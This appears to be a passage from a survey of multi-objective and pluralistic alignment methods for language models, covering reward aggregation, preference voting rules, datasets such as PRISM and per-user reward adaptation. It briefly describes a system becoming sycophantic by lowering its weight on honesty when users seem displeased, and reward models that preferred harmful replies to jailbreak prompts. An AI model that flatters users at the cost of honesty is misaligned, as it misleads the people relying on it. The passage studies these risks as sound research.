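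Chen and colleagues prove that their training approaches a point where no small step improves every value, and that the weighted sum has also stopped improving at such a point. RACO may follow a better path to such a point, and in a large model different paths can lead to different points, but the developers' weights still determine which points training can end at.

In an older approach, rewarded soups, developers set the trade-off after training. As Vamplew and colleagues describe it, developers start from one pretrained model, fine-tune a separate copy for each value, and then average the copies' parameters in any proportions they choose. Two training runs can therefore produce a range of models. Averaging the parameters of policies A and B would produce a single new model with its own behaviour, rather than the coin toss. That model might resemble C, but averaging does not guarantee it.

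### How adding rewards can erase a difference

Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO) is a widely used form of RL for language models. The policy generates a group of responses to the same prompt, and each one receives a reward. GRPO then compares each response with the rest of its group:

advantage = (reward − group mean) / group standard deviation

The standard deviation measures how spread out the group's rewards are. Training makes responses with positive advantages more likely and those with negative advantages less likely, by an amount that depends on the size of the advantage. When there are several rewards, developers usually add them up and apply the formula to the total.

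*GDPO* (Liu, Dong and colleagues, January 2026) showed that this order loses information. Suppose a judge gives each of two replies one point if it is accurate and another if it is kind. If the first reply is neither and the second is only accurate, the totals are 0 and 1. Their mean is 0.5 and their standard deviation is 0.71, so the advantages are −0.71 and +0.71. If the second reply is both accurate and kind, the totals are 0 and 2. The mean is now 1 and the standard deviation 1.41, so the advantages are still −0.71 and +0.71, and the second reply gets no extra credit for being kind.

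GDPO applies the formula to each reward separately and then adds the results. When the second reply is only accurate, the accuracy rewards of 0 and 1 give advantages of −0.71 and +0.71, and the equal kindness rewards give 0. When the second reply is both accurate and kind, each reward gives −0.71 and +0.71, so the totals are −1.41 and +1.41.

| First reply | Second reply | GRPO advantages | GDPO advantages |
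|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | Accurate | −0.71, +0.71 | −0.71, +0.71 |
| Neither | Accurate and kind | −0.71, +0.71 | −1.41, +1.41 |
| Accurate | Kind | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |

GDPO also rescales the advantages across the whole batch, so that adding more rewards doesn't make the training steps larger.

The last row shows a limit of the method. When one reply is accurate and the other is kind, the separate advantages cancel out, and with equal weights GDPO does no better than GRPO. The advantages also cancel out in a three-response example where Liu and colleagues expect GDPO to do better. Two responses earn only one reward and the third earns only the other, so the two sets of advantages are exact opposites and add up to zero. GDPO records more accurately how much better one response is, but it cannot settle a direct conflict between values.

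Dividing by each reward's own standard deviation may also exaggerate small differences. If two replies score 0.50 and 0.51 for kindness, and 0.1 and 0.9 for accuracy, the two gaps end up counting equally. This matters little for yes-or-no rewards, which made up most of the rewards in the paper, but it could matter a lot for the finely graded scores of a reward model trained on human choices.

GDPO's measured gains over GRPO were modest. Liu and colleagues trained small models to call software tools correctly and in the right format, and averaged the results over five runs. With 1.5 billion parameters, accuracy was 32.8% with GDPO and 30.2% with GRPO, and the share of responses in the correct format was 80.7% with GDPO and 76.3% with GRPO. With 3 billion parameters, GDPO improved accuracy by 1.7 percentage points and correct formatting by 0.6.

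They also trained three models to solve mathematics problems in no more than 4,000 tokens. On questions from AIME, a difficult school competition, the results were:

| Model | Accuracy before training | After GRPO | After GDPO | Over the length limit, before → GRPO → GDPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-1.5B | 29.8% | 23.1% | 29.4% | 91.5% → 10.8% → 6.5% |
| DeepSeek-R1-7B | 55.4% | 50.2% | 53.1% | 85.6% → 2.1% → 0.2% |
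| Qwen3-4B-Instruct | 63.7% | 54.6% | 56.9% | 71.3% → 2.5% → 0.1% |

GDPO beat GRPO on both measures here, but both methods left the models less accurate than before training, so the models became briefer partly by giving up accuracy. On easier tests, accuracy often rose after training, and GRPO was sometimes slightly ahead of GDPO. In programming, with a third reward for code that runs without errors, the two methods had similar success rates, but GDPO produced fewer errors and fewer overlong responses.

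Xu, Chen and colleagues separately compared GDPO with GRPO in *GPDPO* (October 2026). They trained two models with two and then three rewards, and tested them on 597 tool-use questions. GDPO was more accurate in three of the four settings, by 0.5 to 1.3 percentage points, and less accurate in the fourth, at 62.3% against 64.2%. Each figure comes from a single run, and half a point is only three questions, so this is weak evidence for either method.

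Xu and colleagues focused mainly on responses that are above average on one reward and below average on another, which an earlier method discards because their rewards seem to conflict. These responses can still be compared with others. For example, a reply that is very accurate and a little unkind is clearly better than one that is equally accurate and less kind. With two rewards, 88% of the discarded responses could be paired with another response in their group so that one of the two was at least as good on both rewards and better on one. Xu and colleagues turned such comparisons into preference pairs and trained on them alongside the usual rewards.

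Their method had the highest accuracy in all four settings. In one setting, ranking the responses by total reward instead lowered accuracy from 65.0% to 61.8%. This suggests that keeping values separate can help even when nobody plans to change their weights. However, all these rewards came from programs that checked correctness, format and length, and people's judgements of kindness or honesty would be much noisier.

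### When a larger weight doesn't set a priority

Liu and colleagues found that giving accuracy a larger weight than brevity can have surprisingly little effect. They kept the weight on correct answers at 1 and lowered the weight on staying within the length limit. Lowering it from 1 to 0.75 or 0.5 barely changed how often the model's AIME answers were too long. The model clearly began to write more only when the weight was 0.25.

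This is probably because brevity was much easier to learn. The model can increase the length reward immediately by writing less, whereas getting more difficult problems right takes many more training steps. The weights set how much each reward counts without accounting for how easy it is to increase.

A better solution was to give the length reward only when a short answer was also correct. With GDPO, this raised the 7-billion-parameter model's accuracy on AIME from 53.1% to 57.7%, higher than before training. The share of overlong answers rose from 0.2% to 12.3%, still far below the original 85.6%. The change also made the effect of adjusting the weight on length more predictable.

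The same rule could apply to the panicking speaker, with a reply getting credit for kindness only if it was accurate. A reply that was both would earn two points, an accurate but unkind reply would earn one point, and a kind but inaccurate reply would earn none. No weighted sum can reproduce this, because if kindness has any positive weight, a kind but inaccurate reply scores higher than a reply that is neither. Conditional rewards suit values that people would refuse to trade for others, if the judge can reliably tell when the condition is met.

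### Letting one person set the priorities

In the methods above, developers choose the weights, thresholds and conditions. A system can instead work out a person's weights from their choices between examples, which helps because few people could say whether they want 60% or 70% of the weight on honesty.

In *MORAL* (2022), Peschl, Zgonnikov and colleagues trained a software agent to follow several social norms. The agent first learns a separate reward for each norm from demonstrations. It then keeps a probability distribution over possible weightings of these rewards. A person compares two examples of behaviour, the system updates the distribution, and training continues with the new estimate.

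A simplified version, with only three possible weightings, shows how an update works. Suppose the system starts out thinking them equally likely and asks the person to choose between policies A and B from the earlier example. The Bradley-Terry formula gives the chance of each answer under each weighting. If the person chooses B, the harmless policy, the probabilities change as follows:

| Weight on helpfulness | Probability before | Chance of choosing B | Probability after |
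|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 33% | 65% | 43% |
| 50% | 33% | 50% | 33% |
| 80% | 33% | 35% | 24% |

The last column is the product of the two before it, rescaled to add up to 100%. The average estimate of the weight on helpfulness falls from 50% to 44%. One answer is only weak evidence because people sometimes choose inconsistently, but further answers can narrow the range quickly.

The experiments used two small grid worlds, one with a delivery task and one with an emergency task, and a program answered the questions. *MORAL* needed 25 questions, whereas the comparison method, which learned a single reward model from choices alone, received 1,000. These counts are not directly comparable, because *MORAL*'s agent had already learned what each norm involved from demonstrations and needed the questions only to set the weights. For a language model, learning a reliable score for honesty could take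 far more judgements than deciding how much weight to give it.

The person's answers also can't lead the system to an option that no weighting selects. Peschl and colleagues use the term "convex coverage set" for the options that some weighting selects, and policy C is outside it. Someone who wanted C could answer every question truthfully and still get A or B.

*Human-in-the-Loop Policy Optimization for Preference-Based Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning*, from the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning, presents PBMORL, a system that develops many policies in parallel and asks a person to compare pairs of them. It then concentrates on the kinds of trade-off the person seems to like, while still exploring others. This approach is based on the premise that people often don't know what they want until they see different behaviours, but would be overwhelmed by seeing the whole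 Pareto front.

In one demonstration, PBMORL trained a simulated four-legged robot to run with a gait that looked natural, "like a dog", and used less energy. The researchers also compared it with eight other algorithms on seven simulated movement tasks and on the design of a network of small electricity grids, and report that it matched preferences better. These tasks are more complex than grid worlds, but they also suit the method unusually well because a person can judge a robot's gait from a short video. A language model can receive millions of different requests, and two or three sample replies may reveal little about how it handles the rest.

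A person can also correct a trade-off after seeing its effects. In *AI apology*, Harland, Dazeley and colleagues (2023) built an agent that learns a set of policies and starts with one of them. As Vamplew and colleagues explain, it observes the user's reaction after each action. If the user seems displeased, the agent apologises, updates its estimate of what the user cares about and switches to a policy that fits it. The apology may include an acknowledgement, an explanation and an intention to behave differently.

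Harland and colleagues tested the agent on a simulated task with two side effects that the user might want it to avoid. In several configurations, it was almost always right about when to apologise and for what, and in some scenarios it then avoided the side effects completely. Finding the cause of a user's displeasure is fairly easy when there are only two possibilities, but a user who frowns at a chatbot's reply might object to its tone, length or accuracy, or to the news it contains.

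In a follow-up, *Adaptive Alignment*, Harland, Vamplew and colleagues (2024) propose a more general system that would use signals such as facial expressions to choose between trained policies. It could switch directly to a new policy or move gradually along the Pareto front, which would be slower but might feel more stable to the user. They have not tested the system, and they note that it could correct itself only after doing something unwelcome. They also warn that letting it review its own behaviour could hide problems. The idea could extend to storing separate weights for each user.

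Inferring priorities from users' reactions is also risky. If the speaker who believes rehearsing is harmful looked annoyed at being corrected, and the system responded by putting less weight on honesty, it would become sycophantic. Developers could reduce this risk by setting a minimum for honesty that users' reactions cannot lower. The minimum would have to apply to each reply rather than to an average across replies, since a user misled about one important fact gains little from honesty elsewhere.

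## Learning from people who disagree

A system can estimate one user's priorities from that user's choices. But most users of a general-purpose model get the same default behaviour, which developers train on the choices of many people who want different things. An ordinary reward model combines those choices into one score for each response. This amounts to applying a voting rule, though few developers choose the rule deliberately.

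### One score for divided opinion

Zhang, Milli and colleagues (2025), in *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture*, give the example of a user who tells a chatbot that they are struggling with a loss. Some people would want a reply that affirms the user's faith, and others would want a secular one. Suppose a model can give three replies:

- A offers religious comfort.
- B mentions faith as one of several sources of support.
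- C gives only secular advice.

Suppose also that 60% of judges rank the replies A, B, C, and 40% rank them B, C, A. The table gives the share of judges who would pick each reply over each of the others:

| Reply | Against A | Against B | Against C | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | – | 60% | 60% | 60% |
| B | 40% | – | 100% | 70% |
| C | 40% | 0% | – | 20% |

Response A wins both of its head-to-head votes, but a reward model fitted to evenly sampled comparisons ranks response B first. *Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) proves that with enough data, a Bradley-Terry reward model always ranks responses by their average win rate. This is the Borda count, a voting rule that gives a candidate a point for every rival a voter ranks lower.

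The reason lies in the loss. Training stops when changing a response's score no longer reduces the loss, and for response y this happens when

Σ σ(r(y) − r(z)) = Σ P(y over z)

where both sums run over the other responses z. The left side is the number of wins the model predicts for y, and the right side is the number y actually gets. A higher score means more predicted wins, so the responses with the most wins overall end up with the highest scores.

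In this example, the best-fitting scores are 0 for A, 0.31 for B and −1.24 for C. They imply that 58% of judges would pick B over A, but only 40% would. No three scores could fit every pair. B and C would need equal scores because each wins 40% of its comparisons with A, but every judge prefers B to C.

Training the policy then hides the split. If the model starts out giving each reply equally often and β is 0.1, the best policy gives B about 95% of the time.

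B seems the right choice here because nobody ranks it last, whereas A would offer religious comfort to the 40% of people who like it least. But if C were only a badly written copy of B, A would have the better claim. Judges would then favour A's approach by 60% to 40%, and B would win only because the developers had happened to sample a weaker version of it too.

The result also depends on how often each response appears in the data, and collecting more data in the same proportions does not remove this dependence. *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues, 2025) shows that DPO also follows the Borda count, with each rival weighted by how often developers sample it. In the bereavement example, B replaces A in first place when C makes up more than a fifth of the sampled replies. In one of the paper's examples, raising a third response's share from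 2% to 4% reverses the order of the other two.

The Borda count can also reward dishonesty. If just over a third of A's supporters pretended to like C better than B, B's average would fall below 60% and A would come first. A paid annotator may have little reason to do this, but an organised group of users might.

### What choices leave out

Neither rule accounts for how much people care. Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a chatbot that advises school students on applying to American universities. Most of its users come from well-off families and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, a federal award for low-income students. Training on their choices makes the chatbot mention the grant less. This saves most users a little reading, but poorer students may lose their chance of affording university.

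Suppose 80% of users would lose one point of benefit from reading about the grant and 20% would gain ten. Mentioning it gives an average benefit of 1.2 points. If the 20% would gain only two points, the average is a loss of 0.4. The votes are 80 to 20 against mentioning it in both cases, so nobody could tell from the votes which case applies. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that no method can always use anonymous comparisons to rank options correctly by average benefit, even with unlimited data. Shirali and colleagues extend this result to judges whose choices are partly random.

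Giving less weight to strong feelings is sometimes an advantage, because a small group with extreme preferences can be dangerous. But it can also favour an option that hardly anyone strongly prefers. In an example from Shirali and colleagues, a third of people strongly prefer long summaries, a third strongly prefer short ones, and a third slightly prefer medium ones. Medium summaries have the lowest average benefit, yet DPO ranks them first because they win 50.3% of their comparisons with either alternative.

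### How much people disagree

These examples matter only if people want different things from a model. For *The PRISM Alignment Dataset*, Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues (2024) recruited 1,500 English speakers born in 75 countries, including samples meant to match the populations of the UK and the US. Participants first rated how much various qualities matter in an AI model. They then held 8,011 conversations with 21 models, on neutral, personal and controversial topics they chose, and scored the replies from 1 to 100.

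Most participants agreed that factual accuracy, fluency and helpfulness are important, with average ratings between 86 and 89 out of 100. They were far more divided on whether alignment with values is important, with an average rating of 54 and answers spread widely on both sides.

In the US sample, participants would choose even the most popular model's reply over three others at most 45% of the time, compared with 25% if they picked at random. Some of the gap between 45% and 100% must come from topic and luck rather than values. Still, preferences differed among people who had asked nearly the same question, such as whether God exists.

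The choice of judges also affected who benefited. Kirk and colleagues simulated panels that each picked one model for everyone. Panels of 100 white Americans tended to pick models that the whole US sample rated higher on average than the mixed panels' picks, but those models suited non-white participants less well. A developer who checked only the average would have preferred the white panels.

Zhang and colleagues at Meta surveyed 15,000 people in the US, France, Italy, Brazil and India, with a nationally representative sample in each country. Each person saw 20 everyday requests, such as for travel recommendations or help with writing, and chose between four replies to each. Two replies expressed opposite values, one was balanced, and one was a Llama model's default reply. Most of the requests tested two contrasts from the World Values Survey: traditional versus secular values, and economic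 and physical security versus self-expression.

People within every country differed widely on these contrasts, with little difference between countries. Giving each country its own model would therefore leave most of this disagreement unresolved. The researchers selected replies that expressed opposing values, so the survey does not measure how often ordinary replies would divide people.

Most participants' average choices fell near the middle, which may support compromises like reply B. However, someone who wanted a religious reply about grief and a secular one about careers would also average near the middle.

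The 21 models tested on the same requests were much more alike than the participants were. In English, nearly all of them leaned towards secular values and self-expression, and only 41% of participants had average preferences in the range the models covered. This limits what developers can learn, because judges can only choose among the replies they see. When Zhang and colleagues sampled four replies from one model, only 15% of the sets included a traditional reply. Asking the model to write four replies that "represent diverse values" raised this to 60%.

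Fine-tuning on ordinary samples barely moved a model towards any of the four values, even when the replies came from 21 different models. With the more varied replies, the trained models beat the originals about 70% to 90% of the time. The same AI judge labelled the training data and scored the results, so these figures show that models could learn the values but don't show whether people liked the new replies.

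The team then used this method to build Community Alignment, which contains 233,319 comparisons by 3,603 people in the same five countries. Most earlier datasets have one judge per prompt, but here at least ten people judged each of 2,582 prompts, so researchers can see how opinion divides on a single prompt.

### One policy for everyone

If everyone is to get the same policy, the most natural alternative to the Borda count is to maximise the average benefit across people. Developers would need to know more than who won each comparison. Shirali and colleagues show that even a second comparison by the same person helps, because developers can then correct DPO for how much people vary. Finding the policy that exactly maximises the average is much harder. They found a version of DPO that does this if every type of person judges every pair, but it learns only from pairs on which all the types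 agree. They prove that no version of DPO that finds the exact answer can use the other pairs. The alternative is to train a separate reward model for each type and average the scores, which takes more resources.

Even those averages may not measure how much is at stake for each person. In a Bradley-Terry model, a large gap between two scores means that a person consistently chooses one option over the other. A well-off student who always skips the grant information could show as large a gap as a poor student who always wants it, though the well-off student has much less at stake.

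Another option is to protect the group that does worst. MaxMin-RLHF (Chakraborty et al., 2024) learns a reward for each group of judges and trains the policy to raise the lowest group's score. If a first choice is worth two points, a second choice one and a last choice none, reply A scores 2 with the first group and 0 with the second, and reply B scores 1 and 2. The rule selects B because its lowest score is higher.

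Shirali and colleagues object that comparisons reveal only the differences between a group's scores, not which group is worst off. The comparisons would be the same if all of one group's scores were ten points higher. Suppose one group gives reply X a score of 1 and reply Y a score of 0, and a second group does the reverse. Adding ten points to the first group's scores makes the second group worse off under both replies, so the rule selects Y. Adding them to the second group's scores instead makes the rule select X. Averaging the two groups' scores avoids this problem because the extra points raise both replies' averages equally.

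Developers could fix a starting point, for instance by measuring each group's gains over the current model. This makes the rule usable, but choosing the starting point is a value judgement. If the current model already serves one group badly, counting only gains ignores the existing gap.

*Pareto-Optimal Learning from Preferences with Hidden Context* (2024) treats the groups' preferences as separate objectives and looks for Pareto-optimal policies, which avoids ranking the groups. In the bereavement example, this rules out C because everyone prefers B to C, but someone still has to choose between A and B.

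### Keeping the disagreement

Developers can also record the disagreement instead of resolving it during training. Siththaranjan and colleagues propose a reward model that gives each response a range of possible scores rather than a single one. A wide range is a sign that people's choices depend on something missing from the data, such as who the judge was.

They tested it on Anthropic's comparisons, half of which reward helpfulness and half harmlessness, without telling the model which was which. In one version, the text of the responses explained 53% of the variation in scores, compared with 89% when the model learned from the helpfulness data alone and 77% with the harmlessness data alone. The researchers then scored each response by the bottom of its range. An ordinary reward model preferred the harmful reply for 25% of jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get round a model's safeguards.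 The best cautious version did so for 13%, and its accuracy on helpfulness was 66%, compared with 68% for the ordinary model. Such caution makes sense when the objection is that a reply is dangerous, but on questions of faith or politics it could favour bland, inoffensive replies that nobody wants.

*Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment* (Halpern, Procaccia and colleagues, 2025) replaces the single reward with a small set of weighted reward functions. The set is pairwise calibrated if, for every two responses, the share of the weight on functions that favour one response matches the share of people who prefer it. In the bereavement example, the set would be perfectly calibrated if one function with 60% of the weight ranked the responses A, B, C and another with 40% ranked them B, C, A.

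The set can be small. If developers could copy the full rankings of 25 randomly chosen people, the shares would typically be within ten percentage points of the truth. But developers have only scattered comparisons, and Halpern and colleagues prove that finding a perfectly calibrated set is computationally intractable in general, assuming P ≠ NP. The researchers therefore add reward models one at a time, training each on the error that the others leave and then readjusting the weights.

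On four datasets, sets of two to four reward models matched the split of opinion better than any single reward function could, and the gains tapered off at around six models. This comparison is fairly easy to win because Halpern and colleagues count only which response a reward function ranks higher, so a single function treats a 60–40 split as 100–0. An ordinary reward model can predict a 60% chance that one response is preferred. In one of the datasets, the annotators were AI models.

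Calibration on pairs also doesn't determine how people rank three or more replies. Suppose half of people rank three replies A, B, C and the other half rank them C, B, A. Every pair splits evenly, and B is nobody's first choice. Now suppose half rank them A, C, B and the other half B, C, A. Every pair still splits evenly, but B is the first choice of half the people. Asking people to choose the best of three would distinguish these cases. *Direct Preference Optimization with Unobserved Preference Heterogeneity* (Chidambaram, Seetharaman and Syrgkanis, 2026) likewise argues that comparisons of three responses are necessary when annotators differ in ways the data do not record.

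Developers can train a policy for each reward function and then show users several answers, let them pick a policy, or choose one at random according to the weights. For the bereaved user, these options differ sharply:

| What the model does | People who get their first choice | People who get their last choice |
|---|---|---|
| Always gives A | 60% | 40% |
| Always gives B | 40% | 0% |
| Gives A 60% of the time and B 40%, at random | 52% | 24% |
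| Lets each person pick | 100% | 0% |

The random policy reproduces the spread of opinion, but it gives fewer people their first choice than A does and more people their last choice than B does. This variety is useful for writing stories but helps little with personal advice unless the system knows who is asking. Letting people pick looks best in the table, but this assumes a reply affects only the person who asked for it. Halpern and colleagues also warn that a neutral answer or a refusal may be better on very contentious subjects.

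### A few groups with shared meanings

The reward functions in a calibrated set have no labels, so it may be unclear what each one stands for. In *Learning the Value Systems of Societies with Preference-based Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning*, Holgado-Sánchez, Vamplew and colleagues (2026) instead try to learn what values mean to a society, which groups weigh them differently, and how to act for each group. They presented the method at AAMAS, a conference on autonomous agents.

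Each member of the society answers two kinds of question about a pair of behaviours: which is better on a particular value, such as safety, and which they prefer overall. The first kind trains a reward vector that everyone shares. The second sorts people into groups, each with its own weights on the values. The system repeats these steps:

1. It tries out behaviour that suits the current groups.
2. It asks a random selection of people about pairs of those behaviours.
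3. It moves each person to the group whose weights best predict their choices.
4. It updates the shared scores, the groups' weights and the policy for each group.

The researchers used three main measures. Coherence is how often the shared scores agree with individuals about a single value. Representativeness is how often a group's weights predict its members' overall preferences. Conciseness is how often the two most similar groups disagree. A low figure suggests that some groups are redundant.

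They tested the method in two simulated worlds. In one, firefighters balance professional practice against saving lives at any cost, and 15 simulated people hold five different sets of priorities. In the other, a car balances reaching its destination, protecting pedestrians and avoiding bumps, and 28 simulated people hold 14 sets of priorities. The comparison methods were an earlier version that learned from a fixed dataset and an existing multi-objective method that does not look for groups during training:

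| World and method | Coherence, by value | Representativeness | Groups found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Firefighters, fixed data | 86%, 86% | 92% | 2 |
| Firefighters, existing method | 86%, 92% | 92% | 2–4 |
| Firefighters, new method | 97%, 95% | 97% | 4–5 |
| Car, fixed data | 78%, 68%, 63% | 77% | 1–5 |
| Car, existing method | 88%, 75%, 65% | 89% | 5–9 |
| Car, new method | 89%, 88%, 75% | 91% | 4–6 |

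Asking about the system's current behaviour clearly helped, particularly in the car world. The new method also learned meanings better than the existing one, though it predicted overall preferences only slightly better in the car world. Its groups were not very distinct, since the two most similar ones disagreed on only 4% to 5% of pairs. Sometimes two groups with different weights ended up with the same policy. In the firefighter world, fewer than half of the groups' policies were exactly Pareto-optimal, although most came close.

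The method assumes that people nearly agree on what each value means. Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues defend this assumption for settings such as medicine, and argue that we can compare people's priorities only if they share those meanings. In both simulations the assumption was true by design, because every simulated person judged the values by the same underlying scores.

Real people may not fit this method's assumptions. Blair and colleagues' participants disagreed about what "respectful" meant. If two people give the same weight to respect but define it differently, the method could put them in different groups and wrongly report a difference in priorities. Low coherence for respect would be a warning sign, provided that developers asked about each value separately. The method also uses weighted sums, so it can't represent a group that insists on a minimum level of safety whatever the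 other benefits.

### Asking the public about principles

People can also help write the principles that a model learns from. In 2023, Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a research organisation, ran a process called Collective Constitutional AI. About 1,000 American adults proposed principles for an AI model and voted on each other's proposals, casting more than 38,000 votes on 1,127 statements. The voting software identified two groups with different patterns of opinion. When Anthropic wrote the resulting constitution, it left out statements that divided the groups.

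Roughly half of the ideas in the public's constitution also appeared in Anthropic's own. The public's version put more emphasis on objectivity, impartiality and accessibility. Anthropic trained a research model on each. The one trained on the public's constitution showed less bias on a test covering nine social characteristics, and the two did about equally well on tests of language and mathematics. Anthropic later added a principle about respecting disability rights from this process to Claude 3's constitution, so the public had a small effect on a released model. The process reached agreement partly by setting aside questions people disagreed on, much as ETHICS had done.

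In August 2025, OpenAI reported on a survey of more than 1,000 people in several countries. Participants ranked replies to value-laden prompts, and OpenAI compared their views with its Model Spec, a public document that describes how its models should behave. Participants' views mostly matched the spec. Where they differed, OpenAI adopted some changes and decided against others.

Principles may also miss much of what bothers people in practice. Arzberger, Liscio and colleagues (2026), in *Co-Constructing Alignment*, asked 12 researchers to keep diaries of AI replies that did not fit the situation, then held workshops about them. Participants mostly described unexpected answers and social missteps rather than breaches of abstract ethical rules. Some wanted to adjust the model's behaviour or understand it better, and others thought it reasonable to refuse to use it. The participants came from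 the study team's own academic networks, so the study can suggest ideas but does not measure public opinion.

### Can a procedure make a company's values legitimate?

A critic can welcome all this and still deny that it gives a company the right to set the values of a model that millions of people use. Anthropic and OpenAI decided whom to ask and what to ask them, and kept the final say. If a company can discard any answer it dislikes, it has consulted the public without getting its authorisation. A thousand Americans can't consent on behalf of users in India, either. Bao, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment Breaks at the Edge*, add that whoever controls the computing power, data and institutions has a disproportionate influence on which preferences models learn.

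Defenders can reply that somebody has to choose a model's default behaviour, and that a company choosing alone has even less authority. Gabriel argues that people who disagree about values can still accept a fair way of choosing between those values. In elections, for example, the losing side usually accepts the result without changing its mind.

In elections, unlike in the company processes, voters can put forward their own candidates, the government can't ignore the result, and the losers can try again. A public process on AI principles would have a stronger claim to authority if an independent body chose the participants and the questions, if the company had to adopt the results or publish its reasons for refusing, and if people affected later could challenge the results. So the objection is right about the processes held so far, but it doesn't rule out a procedure that could confer legitimacy.

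Even a binding process would need limits, because a majority can vote to treat a minority badly. It would also need a rule for counting votes. In the bereavement example, the same honest rankings favour A under majority rule and B under the Borda count, so a company that lets the public rank replies but picks the counting rule itself still decides which reply wins.

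## Adapting to new people from few judgements

Many requests to a model mainly affect the person making them. If a bereaved user could get the kind of reply they prefer, nobody would have to vote on it. But most people will make only a handful of judgements, far fewer than the roughly 2,000 that Gao and colleagues' reward models needed to do much better than chance. A system that learns from five of one person's choices has to rely on other people's judgements for nearly everything else.

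### Learning how to adapt

Meta-learning trains a model on many related tasks so that it can learn a new one from few examples. Here, each task is to predict one person's choices. Developers divide each person's judgements into a support set, which the model learns from, and a query set, which tests what it learned. An inner step fits a copy of the model to one person's support set. An outer step then adjusts the starting parameters shared by all the copies, so that the fitted copies predict the query sets better.

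The best-known version is MAML, from *Model-Agnostic Meta-Learning for Fast Adaptation of Deep Networks* (2017). If θ is the shared starting point and L_i is the loss on person i's choices, the inner step is

θ_i = θ − α ∇L_i(θ, support set of i)

and the outer step is

θ ← θ − β ∇ Σ L_i(θ_i, query set of i)

where the sum runs over people. Subtracting the gradient ∇ lowers the loss, and α and β set the size of the steps. The outer step measures the loss after adaptation but changes the parameters from before it. It therefore has to work out how a different starting point would have altered the inner step.

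Suppose a reward is a weighted sum of warmth and directness, and everyone starts with weights of (0.5, 0.5). A new person picks a reply to the panicking speaker that scores one point higher on warmth than the alternative and one point lower on directness. The score difference is (1, −1). With α = 1, the inner step goes as follows:

1. The chosen reply's predicted lead is 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × (−1) = 0, so the model gives this choice a probability of 50%.
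2. The gradient of the Bradley-Terry loss is −(1 − 0.5) × (1, −1), or (−0.5, 0.5).
3. Subtracting it from the starting weights gives (1, 0).
4. The lead is now 1, so the predicted probability of the choice rises to 73%.

Suppose this person's query set contains one comparison, in which they chose a reply one point warmer and equally direct. The adapted weights also give that choice a probability of 73%. With β = 0.1, the outer step moves the shared starting weights to about (0.52, 0.51). The weight on directness rises even though the query replies were equally direct, because a higher starting weight on directness makes the person's first choice less probable under those weights, and so makes the inner step larger. One person barely moves the starting weights, but over many people they should settle where a single inner step tends to help most.

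### Meta Reward Modeling

Cai, Li and colleagues applied this idea to reward models in *One Adapts to Any* (January 2026) and called the method Meta Reward Modeling. Each person's reward is a weighted sum of two base rewards that everyone shares. Unlike warmth and directness, the base rewards have no labels, and they are learned from a pretrained reward model's internal representations of responses. The inner step changes only a person's two weights, while the outer step changes the starting weights and the base rewards.

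The outer step also gives more weight to people whose choices the adapted model predicts badly. Each person's query loss L is multiplied by σ((L − τ)/γ), where the threshold τ is set to the median loss in the batch and γ to 0.5. In a batch of two people with losses of 0.4 and 1.0, the multipliers are 0.35 and 0.65, so the second person counts for more than their higher loss alone would imply.

Cai and colleagues trained a model on a random half of the 1,287 PRISM participants who had at least six dialogues, and treated the other half as new users. The model adapted to half of each new user's dialogues and then predicted their choices in the rest. A second test used 40 people who had compared summaries of Reddit posts, with each new user supplying 50 comparisons. They repeated both tests with 20 random splits.

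They also tested three earlier ways of representing a person. VPL turns someone's past choices into an embedding, a list of numbers that the reward model reads alongside each response. PAL describes a person as a mixture of a few typical sets of preferences. LoRe, from Bose, Xiong and colleagues (2025), in *LoRe*, uses weighted base rewards like Meta Reward Modeling, but without a meta-learned starting point. The table gives accuracy for new users:

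| Method | PRISM | Reddit summaries |
|---|---|---|
| One shared reward model | 64.2% | 67.8% |
| VPL | 64.0% | 67.7% |
| PAL | 61.4% | 65.9% |
| LoRe | 63.1% | 68.6% |
| Meta Reward Modeling, older pretrained model | 64.9% | 69.0% |
| Meta Reward Modeling, newer pretrained model | 65.2% | 69.6% |

The best version beat the shared model by 1.0 and 1.8 percentage points. Some of that gain came from the newer pretrained model. With the older one, which most of the competing methods used, the gains were 0.7 and 1.2 points.

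The starting point clearly matters. When the researchers removed meta-learning and fitted each person's weights independently, accuracy on PRISM fell to 63.1%, worse than not adapting at all. It is less clear how much of the gain comes from adapting to individuals. On PRISM, the inner loop took one step with a step size of 0.001, a thousandth of the one in the example above, which would normally change the weights very little. One base reward also did nearly as well as two. With only one, changing a person's weight rescales the scores without changing which response wins, unless the weight turns negative. Much of the improvement may therefore come from a better shared model. However, accuracy rose as new users supplied more examples, which suggests that some adaptation took place.

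Bose and colleagues had earlier reported a much better result for LoRe, with 71% accuracy for new PRISM users, ten points above their shared model. Eldagla, Rane and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Basis Decomposition for Interpreting Preference Heterogeneity*, found that LoRe's released code had formatted the chosen responses as ordinary text and the rejected ones as lists, with brackets and quotation marks, so a model could identify the chosen response from the punctuation. When they formatted both the same way, accuracy in their run fell from about 98% to 59%. Cai and colleagues' much lower figure for LoRe suggests that their comparison did not have this problem.

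### The worst-served tenth

Meta Reward Modeling was right only 37.9% of the time for the tenth of new PRISM users whom it predicted worst. This is below the 50% expected from random guessing, so the model seems to predict the opposite of what these users prefer.

But the lowest scores on a test partly reflect bad luck. These users had about six dialogues each, half of them reserved for testing, and PRISM dialogues average 3.4 turns, so a typical person had perhaps ten test choices. If the model had a 65% chance of correctly predicting each choice by every person, the lowest-scoring tenth of people would still average about 37% accuracy with ten choices each, and about 43% with 15, the median number of test pairs per person in Eldagla and colleagues' own split of PRISM. Predictions for choices in the same dialogue also tend to be right or wrong together, which makes extreme scores more common.

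Chance could therefore produce most or all of this result, even if the model served everyone equally well. The model may still serve some people badly. A better test would find the worst-served tenth of people using half of each person's test choices, then score those people on the other half.

The same problem affects the extra weight given to hard-to-predict people. Someone with a high loss on a few choices may have unusual preferences or may have chosen inconsistently. Removing the extra weight lowered accuracy for the worst tenth from 37.9% to 37.2%, which is less than the typical variation between splits.

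### Learning from examples in the prompt

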